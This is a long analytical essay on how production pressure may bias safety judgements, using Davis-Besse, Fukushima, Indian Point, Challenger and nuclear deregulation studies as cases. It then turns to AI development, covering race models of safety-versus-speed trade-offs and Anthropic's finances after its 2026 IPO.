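The August request put the burden of proof on the licensees, who had to inspect by the deadline or show that waiting was safe. By late November, however, the staff were having to defend the deadline. The commissioners' technical assistants asked why Davis-Besse could run safely on 31 December but not the next day. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date for convenience. The Inspector General found that defending the date distracted them from their own conclusion that they could not be assured of safety without an inspection.

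Many staff also told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, but nobody had seen one at Davis-Besse, and nobody could check properly until the plant shut down. GAO called this a Catch-22. Meserve replied that only an order based on a breach of the plant's licence would have needed a confirmed leak, and that the staff had not planned to use that basis. This legal distinction is sound, and the NRC's lawyers had no objection to the draft order, but the Inspector General was describing what staff believed they needed.

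An innocent explanation is that the staff were cautious about the law and had little experience of ordering shutdowns. The NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, and it had no specific guidance for doing so. One senior official told the Inspector General that the agency tried to be sure it would win before risking a court case. Inspections at other plants also gave some reassurance, because they had found no cracks that posed an immediate danger. Any single deadline is somewhat arbitrary, so it was fair to ask the staff to explain theirs.

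That explanation works less well for the date they accepted instead. FirstEnergy said it could not start refuelling before 16 February because it could not get the fuel any sooner. Like the staff's reason for 31 December, this was a practical reason unconnected with cracks, yet the Inspector General does not describe anyone asking why the plant would be safe on 16 February but not on 17 February. The NRC had a better reason for giving another plant, D.C. Cook, a 19-day extension, because that reactor had already been shut for part of the year, which gave any cracks less time to grow.

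### The five safety principles

Because the NRC had no guidance on shutdowns, its staff borrowed the rules for changing a plant's licence. These set out five principles:

- The plant meets current regulations.
- It keeps several independent barriers against a release of radioactivity, an approach known as defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in the risk of core damage is small.
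- Someone monitors the effect of the change.

According to GAO, the staff thought in mid-September that Davis-Besse met the principle on regulations and failed the other four. According to the Inspector General, when the staff explained their decision to the commissioners' assistants on 30 November, they still counted four principles as not explicitly met. But they now thought that the plant was probably breaking regulations, and that it met the principle on risk because the added risk of core damage was small enough.

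The staff's assessment therefore moved in FirstEnergy's favour only on the principle that depended on a calculated number, and GAO could not find a record of how the assessment had changed. The number was also very uncertain. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* reproduces the briefing slide, which gave a range for the added risk whose highest value was more than 100 times the lowest.

The decision can be explained fairly well without concern about cost. The staff could not confirm the state of the regulations, barriers, margins or monitoring without inspecting the lid, so Davis-Besse would have failed those four principles on 30 December as well as in February, and they were little help in choosing between the dates. A plant was supposed to meet all five principles, but the staff had no rule for what to do if it failed some. Analysts may also have had good reasons to revise the risk estimate,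 since FirstEnergy sent them more information during October and November.

Because the records are missing, we can't check whether they did. The NRC sent FirstEnergy a written explanation only in December 2002, a year after the decision and nine months after the discovery of the cavity. The agency called the delay an oversight. GAO found that the letter did not fully explain how the staff had applied the principles. An explanation written so late is also weak evidence of what the staff thought at the time.

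### The compensatory measures

A compensatory measure is a temporary precaution that a licensee offers in exchange for permission to keep operating. On about 27 November a senior NRC manager told the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company that a shutdown order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. A list arrived the same afternoon, and the staff voted the next day. The Inspector General gives FirstEnergy's commitments:

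- It would start refuelling on 16 February instead of 30 March.
- It would inspect every nozzle during that shutdown.
- It would lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F.
- It would keep backup safety systems available by doing as little maintenance on them as possible while the reactor ran.
- It would provide extra training and dedicated personnel.

The earlier shutdown date reduced the added risk the most. It cut the time the plant would run past the NRC's deadline from the 89 days FirstEnergy had planned to 47, which would nearly halve the added risk if the risk per day stayed constant. The agreement still let the plant run 47 days longer than the NRC's deadline would have.

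Lowering the temperature helped much less. FirstEnergy claimed that it would reduce the chance of core damage from a cracked nozzle by 16 per cent, a figure that *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* dismisses as essentially made up. That seems unfair, because with the activation energy engineers commonly use for this alloy, about 130 kilojoules per mole, the standard formula gives about 16 per cent slower crack growth for a drop of seven degrees Fahrenheit. But slowing growth by 16 per cent for seven weeks does not reduce the chance of core damage by 16 per cent. An NRC engineer calculated that over two months the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth by less than 2 of the 360 degrees around a nozzle, and some cracks at another plant had reached about 165 degrees. One official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing".

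The staff did think that one measure, dedicating an operator to starting emergency cooling by hand, would significantly reduce the risk. In December the NRC's inspectors at the plant learned that this operator would be unlicensed and would keep their other duties. An NRC risk analyst then wrote that such a person could add at most another pair of eyes. A colleague replied to similar doubts by pointing to the briefing and checklist the operator would receive. The Inspector General found no evidence that the staff recalculated the risk after the two sides settled what "dedicated" meant.

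Meserve may be right that the misunderstanding did not affect the risk assessment. If so, the measure the staff valued most made no difference to the assessment, and there must have been another reason for dropping the order.

The staff accepted the offer within a day, before they understood it, and did not revisit the decision when one of its terms turned out to mean less than they had thought. The innocent explanation is that they already considered the risk acceptable and took the precautions as a bonus. Regulators often negotiate with licensees, and even a small precaution can be worth having. Meserve also points out that the staff had always said they would consider new information before issuing the order. This explains why they listened to the offer, but not why they accepted it so quickly or did not reconsider.

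### Bias or legal caution at the NRC

The staff's predictions about cracks held up well. The inspection found 24 cracks in five nozzles, and only one ran around a nozzle, the direction that could make it break off. That crack was just over an inch long and did not go right through the metal. Staff told the Inspector General that the damage to the nozzles was less than their conservative estimates. If a wish to spare FirstEnergy had distorted those estimates, they should have been too low. (The staff had not considered corrosion of the lid at all, but neither had most of the people arguing for a shutdown, so cost is a poor explanation for that omission.)

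Any bias is therefore more likely to have affected the standard of proof than the crack estimates. The staff asked more of the case for closing Davis-Besse than of the case for running it. They demanded a technical reason for the date that would close the plant, accepted a practical one for the date that kept it open, and did not recalculate when a precaution proved weaker than expected. Concern about cost could explain this pattern, but so could fear of losing in court at an agency with almost no experience of ordering shutdowns, so the evidence does not show that the staff acted to save FirstEnergy money.

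## Do other nuclear plants show the same pattern?

FirstEnergy was one of several companies facing the NRC's year-end deadline for nozzle inspections in 2001. The others had the same regulator and the same reason to avoid an unplanned shutdown. If production pressure alone explained the delay at Davis-Besse, we would expect more of them to have resisted the deadline.

### The other plants under the 2001 bulletin

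Several owners lost little by meeting the deadline because they had already planned a refuelling shutdown for that autumn. The owners of Three Mile Island 1 and Oconee 3 inspected their nozzles during such shutdowns. The owners of at least four vulnerable reactors had a harder choice between shutting down just for the inspection and persuading the NRC to wait.

| Reactor | What the owner did | What inspectors found |
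|---|---|---|
| North Anna 2 | Shut down specially in autumn 2001 | A leaking nozzle with a crack through its weld |
| Surry 2 | Shut down on 19 November 2001 | No damage |
| D.C. Cook 2 | Waited until January 2002, with the NRC's agreement | No damage |
| Davis-Besse | Waited until February 2002, with the NRC's agreement | Cracked nozzles and the cavity in the lid |

According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, Dominion shut two of its reactors, at North Anna and Surry, because the NRC was threatening to order it to. NRC staff had also drafted an order for D.C. Cook 2, telling its owner that it had given no adequate basis for running past 31 December. One sentence of the draft names Davis-Besse instead of Cook, so the staff seem to have adapted one text for both plants. By 21 November they had decided that Cook could run until its planned shutdown (Burkhart 2001, *Daily Status Report for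 Wednesday, 11/21/01*), although its owner was not proposing the kind of inspection the bulletin recommended.

Dominion also stood to lose money, so production pressure cannot fully explain what FirstEnergy did. The two companies may have differed in how seriously they took the threat. Burkhart passed on an inspector's account of a management meeting at Davis-Besse, where managers were cautiously optimistic that the NRC would approve the delay, even though its staff had told them days earlier that the delay was not justified. Four reactors are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the clean result at Cook shows that agreeing to a delay is not in itself a sign of bad judgement.

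The inspections also show how easily engineers can accept a harmless explanation. At North Anna 1, Dominion had found marks on the welds and concluded that they were only on the surface, and the NRC staff had agreed. When Dominion found similar marks at North Anna 2, the staff insisted that it cut into the metal to prove they were harmless, and the company found the crack by doing so. At Oconee 3, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the owner had at first dismissed signs of cracking as inconsequential. In each case people accepted the welcome explanation until somebody checked it, although at North Anna 1 they included regulators, who earned nothing from the plant.

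The industry's ranking of which plants would crack first was also imperfect. The model had predicted that Arkansas 1 would not crack until after more than 15 years of full-power operation from January 1997, but inspectors found cracking there in February 2001. Overall, though, the ranking sorted the plants fairly well. By 21 November, nozzle inspections had found cracks or leaks at 10 of the 11 high-ranked plants inspected. By April 2002, inspectors had found cracks at only two of the plants ranked moderate and none of those ranked low, according to the NRC meeting transcript *Materials and Metallurgy (CRDM)* (2002).

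The low-ranked plants had also looked least carefully. Their inspections were visual, and some may have left the insulation on the lid. Millstone 2, which was ranked moderate, used ultrasound and found three cracked nozzles that a visual inspection would have missed, because the cracks had not gone all the way through the metal. When one of the NRC's advisers asked whether he should take only "cold comfort" from the clean results, an NRC engineer answered that he would take "warm comfort". The NRC had not asked the low-ranked plants for a more thorough inspection, so their lack of evidence came from a rule, not a decision to save money.

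### The same cracks in France, Sweden and Japan

Regulators abroad took nozzle cracks more seriously. GAO reports that France made operators remove the insulation and inspect the nozzles at every refuelling shutdown, and more often if they found signs of cracking. The operators decided that replacing the lids made more economic sense. In Japan, companies replaced the lids they thought most likely to crack before finding any cracks in them. France and Sweden also installed better leak monitors, although the NRC says they cannot detect leaks as small as those from a typical cracked nozzle.

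The NRC knew about the French cracks. In an internal memo of December 1994, its staff accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid. Some analyses suggested that the corrosion would need at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength, so they did not treat it as a short-term problem. The NRC asked owners about their inspection plans in 1997, decided that existing inspections were enough, and did not return to the subject until Oconee's cracks in 2001. Counted from the date of the memo, the six to nine years would have run out between 2000 and 2003. (The corrosion actually begins when a nozzle starts to leak, which nobody was in a position to know.)

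Money also influenced the French decision, but strict inspections made a new lid the cheaper choice, so the financial incentive favoured safety. The contrast does not prove that the Americans were biased. The French may have replaced some lids that would never have leaked. The NRC's view that the cracks grew slowly was reasonable given the evidence it had by then, but it was wrong to stop collecting evidence that could have changed its mind.

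### Tokyo Electric's tsunami calculation

Japan's nuclear industry did not treat tsunamis as cautiously as it treated nozzles. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated that the highest tsunami it needed to plan for at Fukushima Daiichi was 5.7 metres. It used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that assumed great earthquakes would occur only where they had struck before, and the historical record showed none of the relevant kind in the ocean trench off Fukushima. That July, the government's earthquake research panel concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch.

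In 2008 engineers calculated what the panel's forecast would mean for the plant. They took a model of the 1896 Sanriku earthquake, which had devastated the coast further north, and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. The model produced a tsunami of 15.7 metres, and the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. In June staff showed the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive. On 31 July he decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and to keep using the old method in the meantime. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers present, later testified that he had not expected this and felt the strength drain out of him.

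TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to roughly that height, and three reactor cores melted.

TEPCO had reasons to want a lower tsunami estimate. Its staff had told Muto that offshore defences could cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. The company was already losing money because an earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Kazuhiko Yamashita, who ran TEPCO's earthquake engineering centre, told prosecutors that managers had been willing to act on the forecast until the calculated height passed 10 metres, when they began to fear the cost and a possible shutdown. In October 2012, a TEPCO reform task force admitted that the company had been afraid to add safety measures because doing so might suggest that its plants were unsafe and lead to lawsuits or closures.

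Muto said the forecast was not reliable enough to act on. The forecast was not based on any record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and a separate government disaster council had left that scenario out of its planning in 2006. The government's investigation committee, which reported in 2011 and 2012, recorded that Muto and a colleague, Masao Yoshida, had not believed such a tsunami would come. Yoshida later took charge of the plant and was there when the tsunami struck, so it is hard to doubt his sincerity. The parliamentary commission of 2012 judged the company much more harshly. It called the accident man-made and found that TEPCO and its regulators had known the plant needed better protection but had put off the work.

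The courts have disagreed as well.

| Ruling | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019; upheld on appeal in 2023 and by the Supreme Court in 2025 | Were former executives criminally negligent? | No. The forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Was the state liable to residents for failing to order protection? | No. Defences built for the forecast tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger in extent. |
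| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did former executives owe the company damages? | Yes, about 13 trillion yen. The forecast was credible, and they should not have waited without taking interim precautions. |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Was the 2022 damages award right? | No. The executives did not have enough reason to foresee such a tsunami. |

These rulings concern what the executives were obliged to do, so they do not settle whether the reasoning was motivated. Yamashita's statement is the most direct evidence that cost changed the plan, but the criminal court doubted part of it. An acquittal is also compatible with considerable bias, because prosecutors had to prove guilt to a high standard and the court was asking whether the danger justified a shutdown, the most expensive precaution available.

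The forecast mattered even if it was probably wrong. A 6 per cent chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year, so someone who gave the panel only a one in ten chance of being right would still have put the risk of such an earthquake at about 1 in 5,000 a year. The 15.7-metre estimate assumed one of the worst positions along the trench, so not every such earthquake would have flooded the site. But a flood above the level of the buildings could have disabled several reactors at once, and a common benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year. It was reasonable to study the forecast because of doubts about it, but not to do so little in the meantime. Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai 2 plant further down the coast, used the same forecast and made parts of its plant more watertight.

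TEPCO also checked its two figures unevenly, sending the 15.7-metre result to outside experts for years of study while it went on relying on the lower figure. Motivated reasoning would lead to this, but so would ordinary trust in the profession's standard method. TEPCO later admitted that it had feared closure, which makes motivated reasoning the more likely explanation, although the company was trying to rebuild its reputation after the disaster and so had another reason to make that admission.

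### Tokyo Electric's hidden crack records

An earlier scandal at TEPCO involved deliberate misstatement. In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator revealed 29 suspected cases in which the company had concealed or falsified inspection and repair records, mostly from the late 1980s and 1990s. Many of the cases involved cracks in components inside its reactors. Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for the contractor General Electric, had alerted the authorities two years earlier. TEPCO's president and several other senior figures resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of the company's reactors were out of service for checks.

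The TEPCO staff who hid the cracks may still have been right about the risk. Until 2003, the Japanese government had no rules for deciding how large a crack a working reactor could safely tolerate, so in practice owners had to keep components in as-new condition. Engineers who judged a crack harmless could report it and face a long shutdown, or leave it out of the records. Production pressure clearly affected what TEPCO reported, but the case is weak evidence that it affected what the engineers believed.

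### The steam generator at Indian Point 2

The case most like Davis-Besse happened two years earlier at Indian Point 2, Consolidated Edison's plant in New York State. On 15 February 2000, a tube burst in one of the plant's steam generators. The tubes carry hot water from the reactor, so a burst lets radioactive water into the steam system. Operators shut the plant down and nobody was hurt.

The company had last inspected the tubes in 1997 and concluded that they would hold until the next inspection. That conclusion depended on having found all the serious cracks. Electrical noise in the test signals had hidden the flaw that later failed, and engineers had found a crack of the same type in a similar tube but had not worked out what it meant for the other tubes. In 1999 the NRC let the company postpone the next inspection until its planned refueling in 2000. Part of the argument for the delay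 was that the plant had been shut down for many months. D.C. Cook had also been shut down for many months when the NRC granted its extension two years later, but its nozzles proved sound.

The NRC's Inspector General found in August 2000 that the agency could have spotted the flaw if staff with the right expertise had studied the 1997 inspection results. The NRC gave Consolidated Edison's handling of that inspection a "red" finding, its most serious grade.

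The evidence of production pressure is mostly circumstantial. Consolidated Edison had bought replacement generators in the 1980s and left them in storage, and an extra inspection would have interrupted its output. But nobody has produced a document showing that an engineer considered the cost of a shutdown when interpreting a signal. The company said it had followed the industry practice of the time. Noisy data is enough to explain one missed flaw, but it is a weaker explanation for why engineers didn't follow up on the crack they did find.

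### The Space Shuttle and normalisation of deviance

The best-known gap between risk estimates inside one organisation comes from NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

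The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had little basis in experience. Feynman noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25, and thought special care might reduce the rate to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

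The engineers were too optimistic as well. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated in retrospect that the risk on the early flights had been around 1 in 10. The engineers had less reason to please anyone, but their estimate was still too low by a factor of about ten, presumably because they did not know about some of the ways the shuttle could fail. We cannot measure the bias by the gap between the engineers' and managers' estimates, because that gap leaves out the errors they shared.

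The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation for the Challenger decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She came to think that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. When engineers first found that gas had damaged an O-ring, they analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and accepted it. The next, slightly worse case then looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Production pressure still matters in her account, but it works through budgets, routines and shared standards of proof, so it can affect a decision without anyone wanting a particular answer.

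What happened the night before the launch fits both explanations. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged their data. A Thiokol executive then told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. Some of the engineers felt they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. That looks like pressure reversing the burden of proof. But Vaughan points out that the engineers' argument was weak by the standards NASA usually applied, partly because gas had also got past a seal on a warm day.

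The commission found signs of heat damage to the O-rings on all four of the coldest earlier flights, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers wanted to stop the launch, and they would have had a much better argument if they had compared the flights that had damage with those that didn't. Overlooking this comparison weakened their own case, so it was an honest mistake.

Something similar to normalisation happened with leaks at US nuclear plants. GAO reports that the NRC had not consistently enforced its ban on leaks from the reactor's pressure boundary. The NRC's own task force concluded that this might have reinforced a belief that leaking nozzles did not matter much. If so, an engineer who restarted a reactor with acid deposits on its lid may have learned from colleagues and regulators that deposits were ordinary, without any motivated reasoning. An investigator can try to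 separate the two explanations by looking at people who were also used to the deposits but had nothing to gain from dismissing them. If they judged the deposits as mildly as everyone else did, normalisation explains more than motive does.

### Does more commercial pressure make plants less safe?

The cases so far are individual decisions, but a change in US electricity markets let researchers study many plants at once. From the late 1990s, companies that sold power at regulated prices transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold it on competitive markets. The new owners kept more of the profit from each extra hour of operation, and some policymakers feared that they would cut corners on safety.

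*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold plants with the change at the others over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends and fixed differences between plants. The safety measures were fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. If anything, safety improved at the sold plants, but the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. A 2011 working-paper version was more cautious, reporting that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases increased.

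Davis and Wolfram, two economists who studied the same sales, found that the plants' output also rose, by 10 percentage points. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that both improvements had the same cause. An accident or a forced shutdown loses money, so an owner who keeps the profits has good reason to maintain the plant well.

The improvement is now in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. The effect was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither study found that safety got worse, which is the main finding for the question of production pressure.

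That is good evidence against the idea that more commercial pressure means more malfunctions. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies estimate rare risks honestly, because an owner can reduce everyday faults, which cost money at once, and still underestimate the risk of a disaster that will probably never happen. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Fifty reactors running for ten years make 500 reactor-years. If each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 risk of core damage a year, the expected number of accidents in that time is 0.025. Even if the sales had made the risk ten times as high, there would most likely have been none.

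Davis-Besse itself looked safe on measures of this sort. GAO notes that the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer while the cavity was growing, and that people at the plant sent the NRC only 10 safety complaints between 1997 and 2001, compared with an average of 31 at other plants. Few complaints can mean that a plant is well run or that people there have stopped raising problems.

The study also compares stronger commercial pressure with weaker pressure, because the regulated companies wanted to keep their reactors running too. Hausman adds that the result depends on the regulator being willing to shut unsafe plants and might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

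### Estimates that were too high

If production pressure were the main influence on nuclear risk estimates, few of them should prove too pessimistic, but some have. In 2012 the NRC published its *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses*, which re-examined severe accidents at two US plants, Peach Bottom and Surry. Analysts found that the accidents would develop more slowly and release much less radioactivity than a study from 1982 had assumed. (The NRC has some interest in reassuring the public, but the new work also drew on 30 years of experiments and better computer models.)

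The staff's early assumptions about nozzle cracks were also severe. In NRC's *Preliminary Evaluation of Bulletin 2001-01 Responses for High Susceptibility Plants*, they assumed that a crack already extended 165 degrees around a nozzle and would grow another 165 degrees in a year, at which point the nozzle would break off. On those assumptions, a nozzle could fail within a year of an inspection that had found no leak. No US plant has lost a nozzle in this way. However, the staff chose the figures to be conservative, not as a best guess that later turned out wrong.

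Worldwide experience suggests an error in the other direction, toward underestimating risk. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melted core per 2,800 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. US assessments typically give figures between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The comparison is rough, because it mixes very different designs, and Chernobyl's had no close equivalent in the United States. Still, the pessimism in the earlier examples comes from hazards that engineers had already identified and deliberately treated with caution, whereas the corrosion at Davis-Besse and the tsunami at Fukushima were largely missing from the calculations. Production pressure can influence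 omissions more easily, since leaving a hazard out takes no effort and produces no number for anyone to check.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

Davis-Besse, Fukushima, Indian Point and Challenger are famous because something went wrong. Investigators then searched the records for signs of pressure and found them. They would probably also find signs of pressure in the records of many decisions that ended well, because nearly every plant has a schedule and a budget. Suppose staff accept a date for practical reasons in 80 per cent of decisions that go wrong and 75 per cent of decisions that go right. Finding that they did so before a failure would then be very weak evidence that it contributed to the failure.

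NRC officials defended their Davis-Besse decision to GAO by saying that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. If so, one bad case is a tiny fraction of the total. But most of those decisions cannot have been much like this one, for which the staff had drafted a rare shutdown order and had no specific guidance.

A long run of decisions without an accident is also poor evidence that the decisions were unbiased. Suppose that 30 of the 1,500 each year were biased, and that each of the 30 hid a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. That would lead to about one accident every 330 years, so the NRC could make biased decisions for a generation without an accident revealing the bias.

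This problem is much smaller for the plants covered by the 2001 bulletin, because the NRC chose them for their nozzles before anyone knew the inspection results. They provide the fairest comparison here, though the results are mixed. One owner shut two reactors under threat, and two other owners obtained delays, only one of which was harmless.

Better evidence would require examining ordinary decisions about repairs and inspections. The NRC's task force on Davis-Besse recommended a review of how the industry weighs economic factors when deciding whether to repair equipment. The NRC rejected this recommendation because it considered its existing procedures sufficient. GAO reports that the agency rejected only one other of the task force's more than 50 recommendations.

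## What pressures do AI developers face when they decide on a release?

The owner of a reactor that closes for seven weeks loses sales during that time, but can sell the same electricity when it reopens. An AI developer that holds a model back for seven weeks may lose its customers to a rival's newer one. Researchers have modelled this extra pressure as a race in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

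### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

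A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. An e of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an e of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε changes its prospects in two ways:

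- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as they gain more than they lose. They stop at s = μ/(en), or keep full safety if that formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero at full safety.

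| Setting | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Less enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| Capability matters more (μ = 3, e = 1) | 0% | 40% |

Nobody knows the real value of μ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the formula, cutting safety benefits a developer when it gives a large advantage over rivals, when losing is very unwelcome, and when there are many rivals.

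Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows how capable the others are, a leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, but one that is barely ahead takes almost none. The number of teams has a less consistent effect if each knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, for instance, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

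### Why a firm might race towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) put the idea in more economic terms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. The economists assume that being first is worth a great deal and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

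As more firms enter the AGI race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's July 2026 summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

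In an invented example, a developer values winning the race to AGI at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it stays out, a rival will build AGI with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so staying out is worth −200. If it enters, the risk of catastrophe is the same, but it has an even chance of winning, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 and brings the total to −160. It would therefore enter, although it would be better off if nobody built AGI.

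That calculation assumes that entering does not make a catastrophe more likely. If entering raised the chance from 20 per cent to more than about 24 per cent, the developer would do better to stay out. So the decision depends on the developer's own estimate of how much danger it adds, and a developer that wants to race has a reason to conclude that it adds little.

Neither model includes this kind of bias. In both, the teams and firms know exactly how much risk they are taking, and they take it because their rivals do. A race can therefore explain why a company would knowingly accept a danger, but not why it would misjudge one. Motivated reasoning matters when people at the company would not knowingly accept a danger of that size, or when the company has to assure others that its AI model is safe enough.

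### What would weaken or reverse the result

Both models treat a disaster as equally bad for every competitor, so a careful firm gains no advantage over a careless one. Liability could change this. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the race can stop only if the developer itself bears the cost of ruin, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a developer from risking a damaging accident, but it adds little deterrence when the damages would be several times the company's assets.

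Customers may punish smaller accidents sooner than courts do. If they leave the firm that caused an accident for its rivals, safety becomes a way to compete, much as reliable maintenance made money for the reactor owners Hausman studied. AI customers can leave easily, but they can go to a faster rival as easily as to a safer one. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

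Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found two other ways to reduce the risk. If a firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly, they should slow down too. Giving each firm more resources can also help when there are only a few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but it increases the risk when there are many.

Release dates can also turn into a race, even if firms do not choose how much to spend on safety. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes two firms whose models improve with time, but the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Under one plausible set of values in Qi's formulas (quality approaches its ceiling at a rate of 1 a year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent), a monopolist would release after about 2.4 years. With two rivals, the first release would come after about 0.7 years if the firm that released first could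 expect 60 per cent of the market, and after about 0.2 years if it could expect 80 per cent.

Qi's paper is preliminary and not peer-reviewed. It also assumes that a model always becomes safer as its developer works on it. That assumption fits an unfinished product better than one that is becoming more powerful, because a later model can be both more capable and more dangerous than its predecessor.

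### The money at stake in late 2026

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to examine because the company filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of October it was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

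New models bring in most of this money. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* cites a report by the firm Inviu that more than 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If that is right, these models earned nearly $14 billion in three months. A delay would have cost Anthropic much less than that, because many customers would have kept paying for its older models. But customers clearly move to new models quickly, and some would presumably have moved to a rival's.

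Anthropic has also promised to spend much of its future income. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts its commitments at about $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026. The amount due that year is nearly nine tenths of Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that it must pay for some of the computing power whether it uses it or not, so a year of low revenue would be expensive.

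However, a short delay would not threaten Anthropic's survival. It had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, enough to cover that year's commitments without any revenue. It then raised another $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. But a company can face production pressure without being in danger, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse, where it wanted to avoid a cost of roughly $15 million.

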